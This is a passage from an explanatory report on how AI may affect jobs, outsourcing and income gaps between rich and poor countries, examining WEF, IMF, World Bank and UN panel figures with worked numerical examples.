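The value of a forecast is also unusually hard to measure. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) shows that even a perfectly run trial can give the wrong answer if it lasts only one season. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of flood, and a farmer can spend $10 on precautions that would save him $50 if the flood comes. On average the forecast is worth $30 to him, because 80% of $50 is $40 and the precautions cost $10. But in any one year, he either gains $40 or loses $10. If the flood doesn't come, a trial with a million farmers in the same region would find that the forecast made them poorer. Researchers need data from several years and regions to estimate the average accurately.

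In an experiment in Odisha during the 2025 programme, farmers in 57 areas received the forecast by both automated phone call and text message, while those in 61 other areas received only the text, according to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. Comparing the two groups can show whether the calls helped, but not how useful the forecast was, because both groups received it.

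In Pakistan, farmers who lived where more people received forecasts discussed the weather more and adjusted their work, even if they got no forecast themselves. Such sharing helps people without phones, but it means trials understate the benefit of forecasts, because the comparison group learns some of what the forecast group knows.

Depending on a ministry has risks too. A farmer who gets bad advice from a chatbot loses one harvest, but if a ministry sends a wrong forecast to 38 million people, many may plant at the wrong time in the same year, including some who would never have chosen to rely on AI.

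Sen's distinction applies to governments as well as to people. Several of the best AI weather models are free to download, and some run on a desktop computer, so India and a much poorer country have similar access to them. But India had 60 years of rain-gauge records to test the models against, researchers who could adapt them, and a register of more than 100 million farmers' phone numbers. A government without a register could use radio, which is cheap and reaches people without phones. But without rainfall records, it would be much harder for that government to know whether the forecast was good enough to broadcast.

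## Jobs lost, jobs created and skills that change

Lamanauskas said that AI could displace 90 million jobs and create 170 million, and that about 40% of workplace skills could change by 2030. These numbers match a World Economic Forum survey of employers, but the survey's job figures cover the effects of all large economic trends, and employers attributed only about a tenth of the lost jobs to AI. Poorer countries have fewer jobs that AI could do or assist with, so they may face less disruption but also gain less. Some could still lose work if companies in rich countries use AI to automate services they now buy from India, the Philippines or Kenya.

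### The source of the job figures

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) projects that 170 million jobs will be created and 92 million lost by 2030, a net gain of 78 million, and that nearly 40% of the skills jobs require will change. Lamanauskas named no source, but all his numbers match the report's once rounded. The ITU had used two of them before, when Doreen Bogdan-Martin gave the figures of 170 million and 90 million while speaking at the UN about AI and work in March 2026 (GZERO Media, 2026).

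According to the Al Jazeera article, as reprinted in the Grenada Chronicle, "the technology" could displace and create these jobs. Attributing them all to technology is a mistake, though it is unclear whether Lamanauskas or the reporter made it. The World Economic Forum asked employers which trends, including ageing populations, climate policy and trade restrictions, would change their workforce, and it estimated the effects of several trends separately.

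| Trend | Jobs created (millions) | Jobs displaced (millions) | Net (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trends together | 170 | 92 | +78 |
| Wider digital access | 19 | 9 | +10 |
| AI and information processing | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| Ageing and shrinking workforces | 11 | 7 | +4 |
| Slower economic growth | 2 | 3 | −1 |

AI therefore accounts for about 10% of the displaced jobs and 6% of the new ones. These shares are rough because employers could attribute the same change to more than one trend, as they did when they linked the decline of graphic designers and legal secretaries to both AI and wider digital access. But even if AI's true share of displaced jobs were three times as high, most of the 92 million would disappear for other reasons.

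### How the Forum reached its totals

Between May and September 2024, 1,043 employers with 14.1 million staff answered the survey. Each listed the main jobs in its organisation that it expected to grow, shrink or stay the same, and estimated the size of the changes. The World Economic Forum averaged the answers for each job and applied that average to the number of employees who do the job worldwide, using data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work.

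In a simplified example, thirty employers expect to have 20% more nurses and ten expect no change, so the average is 15%. If the world has 30 million nurses, the method applies that average to all of them and gives 4.5 million new nursing jobs, based on the answers of forty employers.

The largest increase in the report is 35 million more farmworkers, equal to almost half of the net gain. Employers attributed it mainly to climate adaptation and the shift to cleaner energy, but the survey was aimed at companies with at least 500 staff and left out small firms and informal work. The plans of large agricultural companies are a poor guide to the farms that employ most rural people in poor countries.

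The survey covered 55 economies. Six are in Africa, not including Kenya, and none is a low-income country. The ILO had no data on how China's workers divide among occupations, so the Forum assumed they divide as workers do elsewhere. The Forum's totals cover 1.18 billion employees, less than half of its worldwide estimate of 2.76 billion, and it warns readers not to treat the totals as comprehensive.

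Forecasts of this kind can also change quickly. The 2023 edition, which covered fewer workers, projected a net loss of 14 million jobs over five years. Less than two years later, the Forum projected a net gain of 78 million. Employers answered the latest survey in 2024, when AI was far less capable than it is now, so the estimate of 9 million jobs displaced by AI could easily be too low.

A new edition has usually appeared about every two years. In August 2026, the World Economic Forum's list of publications on work, *Our insights and tools*, still offered the 2025 edition's data. The Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) describes four scenarios for AI and jobs in 2030, which the organisation published separately in January.

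### Who gets the new jobs

Lamanauskas warned that many people would face disruption even if the net effect was positive. A country can also lose jobs while the world as a whole gains them. Suppose a rich country with an ageing population gains 100,000 nursing jobs while a poorer one loses 60,000 office jobs. The world gains 40,000 jobs, but few of the 60,000 clerks can train as nurses, move abroad and get a visa.

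The Forum projects that jobs for farmworkers, delivery drivers, builders and nurses will be among those that grow most, while jobs for cashiers, secretaries and other clerical workers will decline. Employers expect ageing populations to create care jobs mainly in richer countries, and growing young populations to create teaching jobs in poorer ones. A clerk who becomes a delivery driver counts as one job lost and one created, whether her pay rises or falls.

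Poorer countries also need more new jobs just to keep the same share of people in work. According to the World Economic Forum, lower-middle-income economies have around 40% of the world's people and will supply most of the growth in the working-age population. The projected net gain is about 7% of existing jobs over five years. If a country's working-age population grew by 12% over the same period, a 7% rise in jobs would leave a smaller share of that population in work.

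### What it means for 40% of skills to change

Employers expect 39% of their workers' core skills to change by 2030. This doesn't mean that 39% of workers will lose their jobs or have to start again. A payroll clerk, for example, might need ten main skills, of which six stay the same, two matter less because software does the calculations, and two are new.

AI isn't the only cause of changing skills either, although employers expect technology to change skills more than any other trend. In 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they expected 35% of skills to change, according to the World Economic Forum. That figure had risen to 44% by the 2023 edition and has since fallen to 39%, which is fairly normal for this survey and only four percentage points above the 2016 forecast.

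Employers in middle-income economies expect more change in skills than those in high-income ones. This is the skills finding most relevant to Lamanauskas's warning, because training is probably harder to get in middle-income economies. The Forum estimates that 59 of every 100 workers worldwide will need training by 2030 and that 11 of those 59 are unlikely to get it, which comes to more than 120 million people. In response to AI, 77% of employers plan to train staff and 41% plan to cut staff where it automates tasks, so many must be planning both.

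### Exposed jobs in rich and poor countries

Al Jazeera cited the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 for the estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the estimate, which is two years older, to a single study. The same figures appeared in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

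The numbers match those in *Gen-AI*, a paper that International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff published in January 2024 (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024). The paper also gives a figure for low-income countries, which Al Jazeera left out.

| Group of countries | Share of jobs exposed to AI |
|---|---|
| Advanced economies | About 60% |
| Emerging market economies | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 26% |
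| World | Almost 40% |

A job is exposed if the abilities it requires overlap heavily with what AI can do, so accounting is much more exposed than farming with a hoe. Rich countries have more exposed jobs because more of their people work with text, numbers and decisions.

Exposure can be good or bad for a worker. Cazzaniga and colleagues therefore also estimated how likely AI is to complement people in each occupation rather than replace them, based on the skills the work requires and its social, ethical and physical setting. A judge and a data-entry clerk may both be highly exposed, but AI is more likely to complement the judge, because most people want a human to decide whether someone goes to prison. By this measure, AI may harm about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies and make workers in the other half more productive.

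Out of 100 jobs in an advanced economy, AI might harm 30 and improve 30. In a low-income country, it can harm or improve at most 26 in total. Cazzaniga and colleagues concluded that poorer countries may have less disruption at first but still fall further behind, because they are less ready to use AI in the jobs where it would help.

The World Bank reported a similar pattern in August 2026. It found that the share of jobs generative AI could automate was over three times as high in rich countries as in low- and middle-income ones, according to Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*. The IMF figures imply a much smaller difference, with the share in advanced economies about 1.5 times that in emerging ones. The World Bank was probably counting only jobs that AI could take over, while the IMF staff also counted those it could assist.

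AI may disrupt jobs in poorer countries before it brings them benefits. The ILO and the World Bank studied 135 economies and found that many workers in the jobs most vulnerable to automation are already online, according to Digital Watch's *Digital divide shapes AI job outcomes*. A bank clerk in Lagos, for example, has a computer and a good connection, so her employer could automate some of her work this year. A village schoolteacher who might plan better lessons with AI may have to wait years for a connection.

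Women may be affected first. THE Journal's *Report Finds AI Will Reshape Work More than Replace It* (2026), in its account of the same study, notes that women hold more of the clerical and administrative jobs that AI can do. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 cites an estimate that the share of women's jobs at risk worldwide is twice that of men's.

All these exposure figures need some caution. Cazzaniga and colleagues assume that people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere, so they give a clerk in Malawi who keeps paper ledgers the same exposure as a Danish clerk who uses spreadsheets. This probably overstates exposure in poor countries for now. Cazzaniga and colleagues also leave out trade and other cross-border effects, which matter a great deal for countries that sell office work to foreign companies.

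### Automating tasks and replacing jobs

Fazl Barez, a senior researcher in AI safety and governance at the University of Oxford, told Al Jazeera that automating tasks is different from replacing entire jobs. He thought that routine office work was particularly exposed but that the scale of any job losses was uncertain.

A call centre agent who works 40 hours a week might spend 16 hours on simple questions, such as where a parcel is, 8 on writing up calls, 12 on complaints and unusual problems, and 4 on training and meetings. If AI takes over the simple questions and the write-ups, it has automated 60% of the agent's hours. It hasn't replaced the job, because someone still has to deal with the complaints and unusual problems.

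But the centre now has 100 people and enough work for 40. To keep them all, it would need two and a half times as many enquiries. Some of the extra enquiries might come if the lower cost persuades clients to offer help at night or in more languages. The rest probably won't, since a cheaper helpline doesn't make people lose more parcels. So up to 60 agents could lose their jobs, even though AI can't do the whole of anyone's job.

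This is why two common reassurances are weaker than they sound. Both can be true even when a call centre dismisses most of its staff. The European Training Foundation's *AI and the job market* gives an estimate that only around 5% of jobs in high-income countries face a high risk of full automation. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, has pointed out that its model Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the US Labor Department's list.

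Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more hopeful argument in May 2026, though he has also warned of mass unemployment. He suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and produce about ten times as much. But for everyone to stay employed, customers would have to want ten times as much. That may happen with software, since many companies want far more programs than they can afford, but it is hard to imagine with payroll processing.

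New workers may suffer most because they learn by doing simple tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October update, found minimal effects on overall employment. But it cites one study suggesting that employment may be falling among young people in jobs that use AI heavily, and others that found declines in translation and in occupations where AI can do a novice's tasks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that the following edition also found no general fall in employment, but less demand for early-career workers in fields exposed to AI.

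### Losing work to AI that someone else uses

Lamanauskas argues that people lose opportunities because they don't use AI. He said that using it affects "your ability to be productive" and to take part in the job market. But an agent in Manila could also lose her job because the American company that pays for her work buys an AI system, even if her own access to AI is excellent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, says AI could make it cheaper for companies to automate services at home than to buy them abroad, which might close off a route that poorer countries have used to develop.

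It could do so even if AI handles only part of the work. Suppose an American retailer gets 100,000 enquiries a month. Each costs $6 to answer in Ohio and $2 in Manila, and managing the foreign contract costs $150,000 a month. Using Manila saves the retailer $400,000 a month, or $250,000 after paying for management. If AI takes over 70,000 of the enquiries, sending the other 30,000 to Manila saves only $120,000, less than the cost of managing the contract, so the retailer moves them to Ohio. If each agent handles 1,000 enquiries a month, Manila loses 100 jobs and Ohio gains 30.

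But AI could also lead companies to send abroad work they once thought too difficult, because it can translate, soften an agent's accent and prompt new agents with the right answers. A Filipino agent with AI still costs much less than an American with the same AI. And if the contractor can cut its management costs as the volume falls, Manila keeps the 30,000 harder enquiries and loses 70 jobs instead of 100. Which effect is larger will probably vary by service, with data entry among the most vulnerable.

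The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, according to its trade association. Those workers hold less than 4% of the country's jobs, but the revenue equals about 8% of national output and arrives in foreign currency. Barez warned that automation could erode governments' tax revenue. Countries that do outsourced work are vulnerable to this because they would lose the income tax those workers paid, while the companies that sell the AI pay most of their taxes elsewhere.

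India's technology industry increased its revenue by about 5% in the year to March 2025 and added around 126,000 jobs, taking the total to 5.8 million, according to estimates by Nasscom, its trade association. Employment therefore grew by a little over 2%, less than half as fast as revenue. AI could explain the gap by letting each programmer do more, but companies could also have raised prices or given work to staff who had been idle.

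In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch and denied that productivity gains from AI were the cause. Companies might overstate AI's role to please investors, or understate it so that customers don't ask for a discount. One company's cuts are weak evidence, and all these figures predate the AI agents of 2026, which are much better at programming.

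Trade policy makes AI's effect on outsourced work harder to measure. In the World Economic Forum's survey, employers who expected trade restrictions to transform their business were 50% more likely than the average employer to plan to bring work closer to home. If Indian or Philippine service exports fall, trade restrictions rather than AI may explain some of the lost contracts. Comparing services could help separate the two causes. Tariffs and political pressure would affect many kinds of outsourced work, whereas AI should first reduce demand for data entry, answering simple customer questions and writing routine code.

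### Why American figures don't settle the matter

McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between AI and overall employment.

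This is good evidence about those two countries so far, but much weaker evidence about the Philippines, because American statistics don't count Filipino workers. In the retailer's case, AI eliminated 70 jobs on balance, but the American figures would show a gain of 30. Rich countries have already sent abroad much of the routine office work that AI does best, so some of the earliest job losses could occur in places where economists have worse data.

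However, many American clerks and call-centre agents still do the same kind of work as people in Manila or Bangalore. If AI were already replacing such work on a large scale, unemployment should have risen among the Americans too, and McCrory didn't find that. So a collapse of outsourcing by mid-2026 seems unlikely. A slower decline is quite possible, especially if companies end foreign contracts first, which is usually easier and attracts less attention at home than dismissing their own employees.

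### Data labelling

AI has also created work in poorer countries. Developers need people to mark pedestrians in photographs, compare two chatbot answers or pick out violent text so that a model can learn to avoid it. People can do much of this work anywhere with a computer and an internet connection, and companies have hired many people in Kenya, India and the Philippines to do it.

Pay for data labelling is often low. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI, through a contractor called Sama, took home about $1.30 to $2 an hour. The work can also end suddenly. In March 2024, Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya with little warning.

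Part of labelling is easy to automate. If a model confidently labels 95% of a set of images and people check only the rest, the human work per image falls by 95%, and developers would need twenty times as many images to employ the same number of people. They do use far more data than they once did. But as models improve, the labels developers still need from people increasingly require a doctor's or a programmer's knowledge, which someone in Nairobi who has spent three years drawing boxes around cars can't easily supply.

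Countries without an outsourcing industry, such as Malawi, have less to lose. But Malawi's government might reasonably have hoped to follow the Philippines, starting with simple work for foreign companies and moving on to better-paid services as its workers gained experience. If AI does the simple work, Malawi can't start that way, and counts of displaced jobs would not include this missed gain.

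## Whether AI will widen the income gap between countries

Most economists who have modelled the question expect AI to raise incomes by a larger percentage in rich countries than in poor ones. This partly supports the last step of Lamanauskas's argument. In the most detailed model, by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the difference is so small that a poor country now catching up would keep catching up, slightly more slowly. Such a country would begin to fall behind only if AI raised growth far more than the IMF staff assumed. For countries that aren't catching up now, even a modest difference would widen the gap.

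### Convergence so far

Income gaps between countries grew for most of the past two centuries. *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett, 1997) estimated that the ratio between average incomes in the richest and poorest countries rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1990. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) found that poorer countries have on average been catching up since the mid-1990s, though slowly. That average counts each country equally, so Malawi has the same weight as India. When countries are weighted by population, the catch-up starts earlier, because China and India began to grow quickly around 1980.

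Many poor countries have made little progress in catching up with rich ones. A World Bank study, *The Great Reversal* (2024), found that in about half of the 75 poorest countries, income per head grew more slowly between 2020 and 2024 than it did in rich countries. If AI raises incomes more in rich countries, it could therefore slow one poor country's progress in catching up and make another fall behind faster.

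### UNDP's warning

In December 2025, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published the report that Al Jazeera cited alongside the interview. Its principal author was the LSE professor Michael Muthukrishna, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, summarised its argument in a set of slides, *The Next Great Divergence*: countries start from very unequal positions, and those with better connections, skills and institutions will gain more from AI and can protect themselves better from its harms. For example, a rich government can pay to retrain clerks who lose their jobs, but a poorer one may not be able to afford it.

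Most of the evidence concerns countries' starting positions. In Asia and the Pacific, the richest country's income per head is about 200 times that of the poorest, and only one in four urban residents can use basic spreadsheet functions. According to the web page for UNDP's report *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people in some rich countries use AI, compared with close to 5% in many low-income ones.

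These figures show that countries are unequally prepared, but that doesn't mean their incomes will diverge. Many poor countries were narrowing the income gap in decades when they also had worse roads, schools and telephone lines. Schellekens gives a wide range of estimates of AI's effect on productivity but doesn't forecast the ratio between rich and poor countries' incomes.

UNDP also reports that nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries. But if those countries have four-fifths of the world's population, people in rich countries are still about 1.7 times as likely to use AI as people in developing ones, which is close to the ratio in Microsoft's figures.

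UNDP has stated its conclusion with varying confidence. According to UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), a press release, AI "could increase inequality between countries" if governments leave it unmanaged. In his slides, Schellekens describes the forces driving countries apart as "likely to dominate". Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) reported that he went further at a press briefing in Geneva, saying that AI "is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries". The evidence supports the press release's more cautious wording much better than his statement at the briefing.

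### A more cautious panel

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first findings appeared in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel called distribution "the unresolved core question" of AI's economic effects. It thought AI may narrow differences between people doing the same task while widening them between firms, regions and countries.

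The panel had two good reasons for not predicting more. First, estimates of AI's total effect vary enormously. In cautious estimates, AI raises total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by less than 1% over ten years. In others, national output is 5% to 7% higher after a decade, and in one scenario of full automation it rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. Second, the evidence comes mostly from the United States and Europe, and from large firms and formal jobs. About two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere, and the panel warned that the findings may not apply to them.

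The panel was much firmer about who makes AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. But countries that don't lead in making a technology can still gain much from using it. The panel is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

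### How AI could favour rich countries

Companies in rich countries will probably reorganise their work around AI sooner than companies in poor ones. The United Nations panel compares this with electricity, which reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. A bank with clean digital records and its own programmers might reorganise around AI in a year or two, while one that still keeps paper files has to digitise them first.

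Investors may also move their money to countries where AI raises returns. If AI raises the return on a project in California from 5% to 7%, they will want a higher return than before from a textile mill in Pakistan. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, included this effect in a model of Asian economies. In the model, better-prepared economies adopt AI early and grow faster immediately, while the others adopt it later and at first grow more slowly because capital costs them more.

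AI could therefore raise a poor country's borrowing costs before the country gains anything from it. If a government owes foreign lenders 60% of a year's national income and interest rates rise by one percentage point, it will pay an extra 0.6% of national income every year once it has refinanced its loans. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) write in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF account of a December 2025 workshop, that rates could rise in anticipation of AI-driven growth. But they found little sign in current interest rates that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon.

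Cheap labour could lose some of its value in factories, as it may in call centres. Suppose a kettle takes $8 of labour to make in Ohio and $1 in Bangladesh, and costs $2 to ship from Bangladesh to Ohio. Making it in Bangladesh saves $5. If AI-guided robots cut the labour in both places by 80%, the kettle takes $1.60 of labour in Ohio and $0.20 in Bangladesh, but shipping brings the Bangladeshi total to $2.20. The work returns to Ohio even though Bangladeshi wages are still an eighth of American ones. Losing such work would be serious for poor countries, because exporting manufactured goods is how South Korea and China caught up.

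AI could also widen the gap through profits. Companies that own AI models, or make the chips they run on, can charge customers everywhere, and their profits go mainly to a few countries. The AI boom is already lifting growth in countries that export the hardware. In the first quarter of 2026, the leading hardware exporters, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, beat the IMF's growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).

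AI didn't necessarily cause that shortfall. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) attributes weaker growth in energy-importing countries to war. The winners also include middle-income countries. Schellekens had named Viet Nam as a country where AI could displace workers and the government would lack the money to support them, but seven months later the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for Viet Nam to 7.5%, citing technology exports. A country can evidently gain a lot by making things for the AI industry, even if AI later displaces its clerical workers.

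### The IMF staff's model

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, simulated how AI would change the output of eight groups of countries over ten years. They had to assume how much AI raises productivity, which economists disagree widely about. Daron Acemoglu assumed that firms can profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks and save 27% of the labour cost of each. If labour is 57% of all costs, productivity rises by 0.7% (4.6% × 27% × 57%). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed 30% of tasks and a saving of 40%, which gives 6.8%. For the United States, Cerutti and colleagues assumed 1.5% in their low case and 4.3% in their high case.

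They then scaled the gain for other countries:

productivity gain = US gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (US preparedness × US exposure) × access

Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States scores 0.77 and low-income countries 0.35. Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. In services that countries mostly don't trade, such as education and construction, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. A low-income country's productivity gain in these services is therefore about a third of the American gain (0.35 × 0.47, divided by 0.77 × 0.67). In farming, mining and manufacturing, its gain is less than a fifth of the American one. The main scenarios set access at 1 everywhere, which means every country can get the AI technology it wants.

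The productivity gains then feed into a model of trade, investment and government policy, which gives these increases in output after ten years.

| Group | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
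| Emerging economies in Asia and elsewhere | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The American gain is twice that of low-income countries, a smaller gap than in productivity, presumably because poorer countries also benefit from trading with richer ones that are growing. In another scenario, export restrictions or shortages halve access for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China. Their gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparedness narrows the differences between countries but doesn't remove them.

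In the model, AI also makes American health care, schooling and similar services cheaper relative to those abroad, which lowers the real value of the dollar, most of all against the currencies of poorer countries. Measured in dollars at market exchange rates, the income gap would therefore widen less than it does in the table. But companies in poor countries would find it harder to compete with American exporters.

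Cerutti and colleagues' finding that rich countries gain more comes largely from their assumptions. Their formula multiplies preparedness by exposure, and low-income countries score lower on both. It doesn't allow for AI being worth more to a country because doctors and engineers are scarce there, which probably makes the gap look too wide. The model also has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out profits that flow to the owners of AI companies abroad, which makes the gap look too narrow. It also omits unemployment and any early slowdown while firms reorganise.

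Newer research reaches similar conclusions without settling these questions. Barhoumi and colleagues were still using the 2025 estimates in April 2026. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, took a different approach, using data on 16 industries in 56 economies. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, also found that AI will probably help advanced economies more "in the near term". BIS's *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) adds that emerging economies differ greatly, and that those that become better prepared could still converge in the long run.

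### Slower catching up or a reversal

Suppose that average income is $40,000 in a rich country, growing by 2% a year, and $4,000 in a poor one, growing by 4%. The table shows how the ten-to-one income ratio changes over 20 years under different assumptions about AI.

| AI's effect on yearly growth | Rich country grows | Poor country grows | Ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 6.8 |
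| IMF high case, continued for 20 years | 2.53% | 4.27% | 7.1 |
| 1 point in the rich country, 0.4 in the poor one | 3% | 4.4% | 7.6 |
| 5 points in the rich country, 2 in the poor one | 7% | 6% | 12.1 |
| 1 point and 0.4 again, but the poor country was growing by only 2% | 3% | 2.4% | 11.2 |

In the third row, the rich country gains two and a half times as much from AI as the poor one, but the poor one keeps catching up. With AI, the poor country's average income reaches about $9,500 instead of $8,800, though it is further behind the rich country than it would have been without AI. The gap widens only if AI adds over two percentage points more to growth in the rich country than in the poor one.

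The difference in the IMF staff's high case is about a quarter of a point. For it to reach two points in the same proportions, AI's economic effect would have to be nearly eight times as large, adding about four points a year to American growth. That is well beyond most forecasts, but AI has improved a lot since Cerutti and colleagues chose their benchmarks, and the high case now looks less like an upper limit than it did in early 2025. The fourth row has the same proportions as the third, with an effect five times as large, and the result is a reversal. So the danger to poor countries depends heavily on how much AI raises growth overall, as well as on how unequally countries share that growth.

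The outcome in the last row doesn't depend on such a boom. A country that was only keeping pace with rich countries would fall behind even if AI's effect were modest, and many of the poorest countries weren't keeping pace to begin with.

The sources differ in what they predict, though they all write of inequality increasing or gaps widening. Cerutti and colleagues and Gambacorta and colleagues mean only AI's effect, with everything else unchanged. By the IMF staff's numbers, a low-income country would keep catching up if it would otherwise have grown at least 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the United States. Schellekens expects a much worse outcome, an end to 50 years of convergence. Che and colleagues expect a temporary divergence in Asia that could last a long time. Participants in the IMF's workshop thought that inequality between countries would grow whether AI spread slowly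 or quickly, but the published account doesn't distinguish slower catching up from a reversal. The UN panel predicts neither slower catching up nor a reversal.

### Why AI might help poor countries more

Denmark has more than 40 doctors for every 10,000 people, and Malawi has fewer than one. An AI tool that is 70% as good as a specialist would do little for a Dane who would have seen the specialist anyway, but a great deal for a Malawian who would have seen nobody. The same applies to tools that offer the expertise of crop scientists, tax lawyers or engineers who can repair a loom. Poor countries grow largely by learning to do what richer countries already do, and AI can explain much of that to anyone who asks. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, saving thousands from preventable blindness.

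AI also spreads more easily than the technologies behind earlier industrial revolutions. Countries had to build railways and power grids before using them, but most potential chatbot users already live within range of a mobile network. According to the UN panel, the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, and ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. By Microsoft's figures, the Global South is only about two years behind the North in the share of people using AI, though the gap in percentage points is growing.

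The price of using AI models has fallen quickly. Barhoumi and colleagues report a drop of more than 99% for some advanced models. After a drop that large, an advice service that once cost a ministry $50,000 a month would cost less than $500.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, help hold down AI prices, even for customers who never download one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Suppose a Kenyan insurer can save $1.5 million a year by using AI. A supplier with no competitors could charge $1.4 million and take nearly all of the gain. If the insurer could instead run an open model almost as good for $200,000, the supplier couldn't charge much more than that, and at least about $1.2 million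 would probably stay in Kenya.

Resistance from workers may also slow AI adoption in rich countries, where more people have jobs that AI could do. In the slower of the two scenarios at the IMF's workshop, unions, licensing rules and regulation all delay adoption. A poor country with few accountants, for example, has no powerful accountants' association to oppose the use of AI.

### Late arrival and light use

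Research on older technologies weakens the argument that AI's rapid spread will narrow the gap. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. If late adoption were the main cause of income gaps, these shorter delays should have narrowed them.

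Comin and Mestieri took up that puzzle in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), a paper that Schellekens also draws on. They separated how long a country waits for a technology from how much of it people there use per head. The wait in poor countries has moved closer to that in rich ones, but the gap in use has widened. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and lower use explains the divergence during the twentieth. Nairobi, for example, has had electricity since the early 1900s, but the average Kenyan still uses less than a fiftieth as much as the average American.

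Suppose a rich country has ten times the income of a poor one, and full use of AI raises a country's income by 10%. If the poor country reaches full use five years after the rich one, it loses some income in the meantime, but the ratio then returns to ten to one. If it instead starts on the same day but only ever uses AI a third as much, its income rises by about 3.3%, and the ratio settles at 10.6 to one.

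Phones and free chatbots help AI reach poor countries sooner. They do less to increase how much people there use it, and much of the economic gain probably comes from heavy use by companies running many AI agents. Poor countries have historically used new technologies less, but AI could break that pattern. They use little electricity partly because it is expensive, and its price has never fallen by 99% in a few years, as the price of AI has. But a company also needs customers, records and managers before it has much work to give an AI agent, and cheaper AI doesn't supply those.

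The argument from scarce experts has a similar weakness. Places with few doctors usually also have few drugs and laboratories, so the people who most need AI's advice are often the least able to act on it. The Indian eye patients kept their sight because a network of clinics could treat them after the AI had found the disease.

### Open models, and models that nobody can buy

Downloading an open-weight model costs almost nothing, but running a large one is expensive. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An advanced AI processor holds roughly 200 gigabytes, so the model needs at least five processors. It usually runs on a machine with eight, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. A ministry or a large bank could buy or rent one and share it among thousands of users, but a village clinic would depend on someone else to provide it.

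Being three months behind hardly matters to a teacher planning lessons, but it could matter to a software company in Bangalore if its competitors in California always have the better model. Poor countries also have no say in whether Chinese and other companies keep publishing their models. The companies could stop if they wanted to charge more or if their governments objected, though they could not take back models people had already downloaded.

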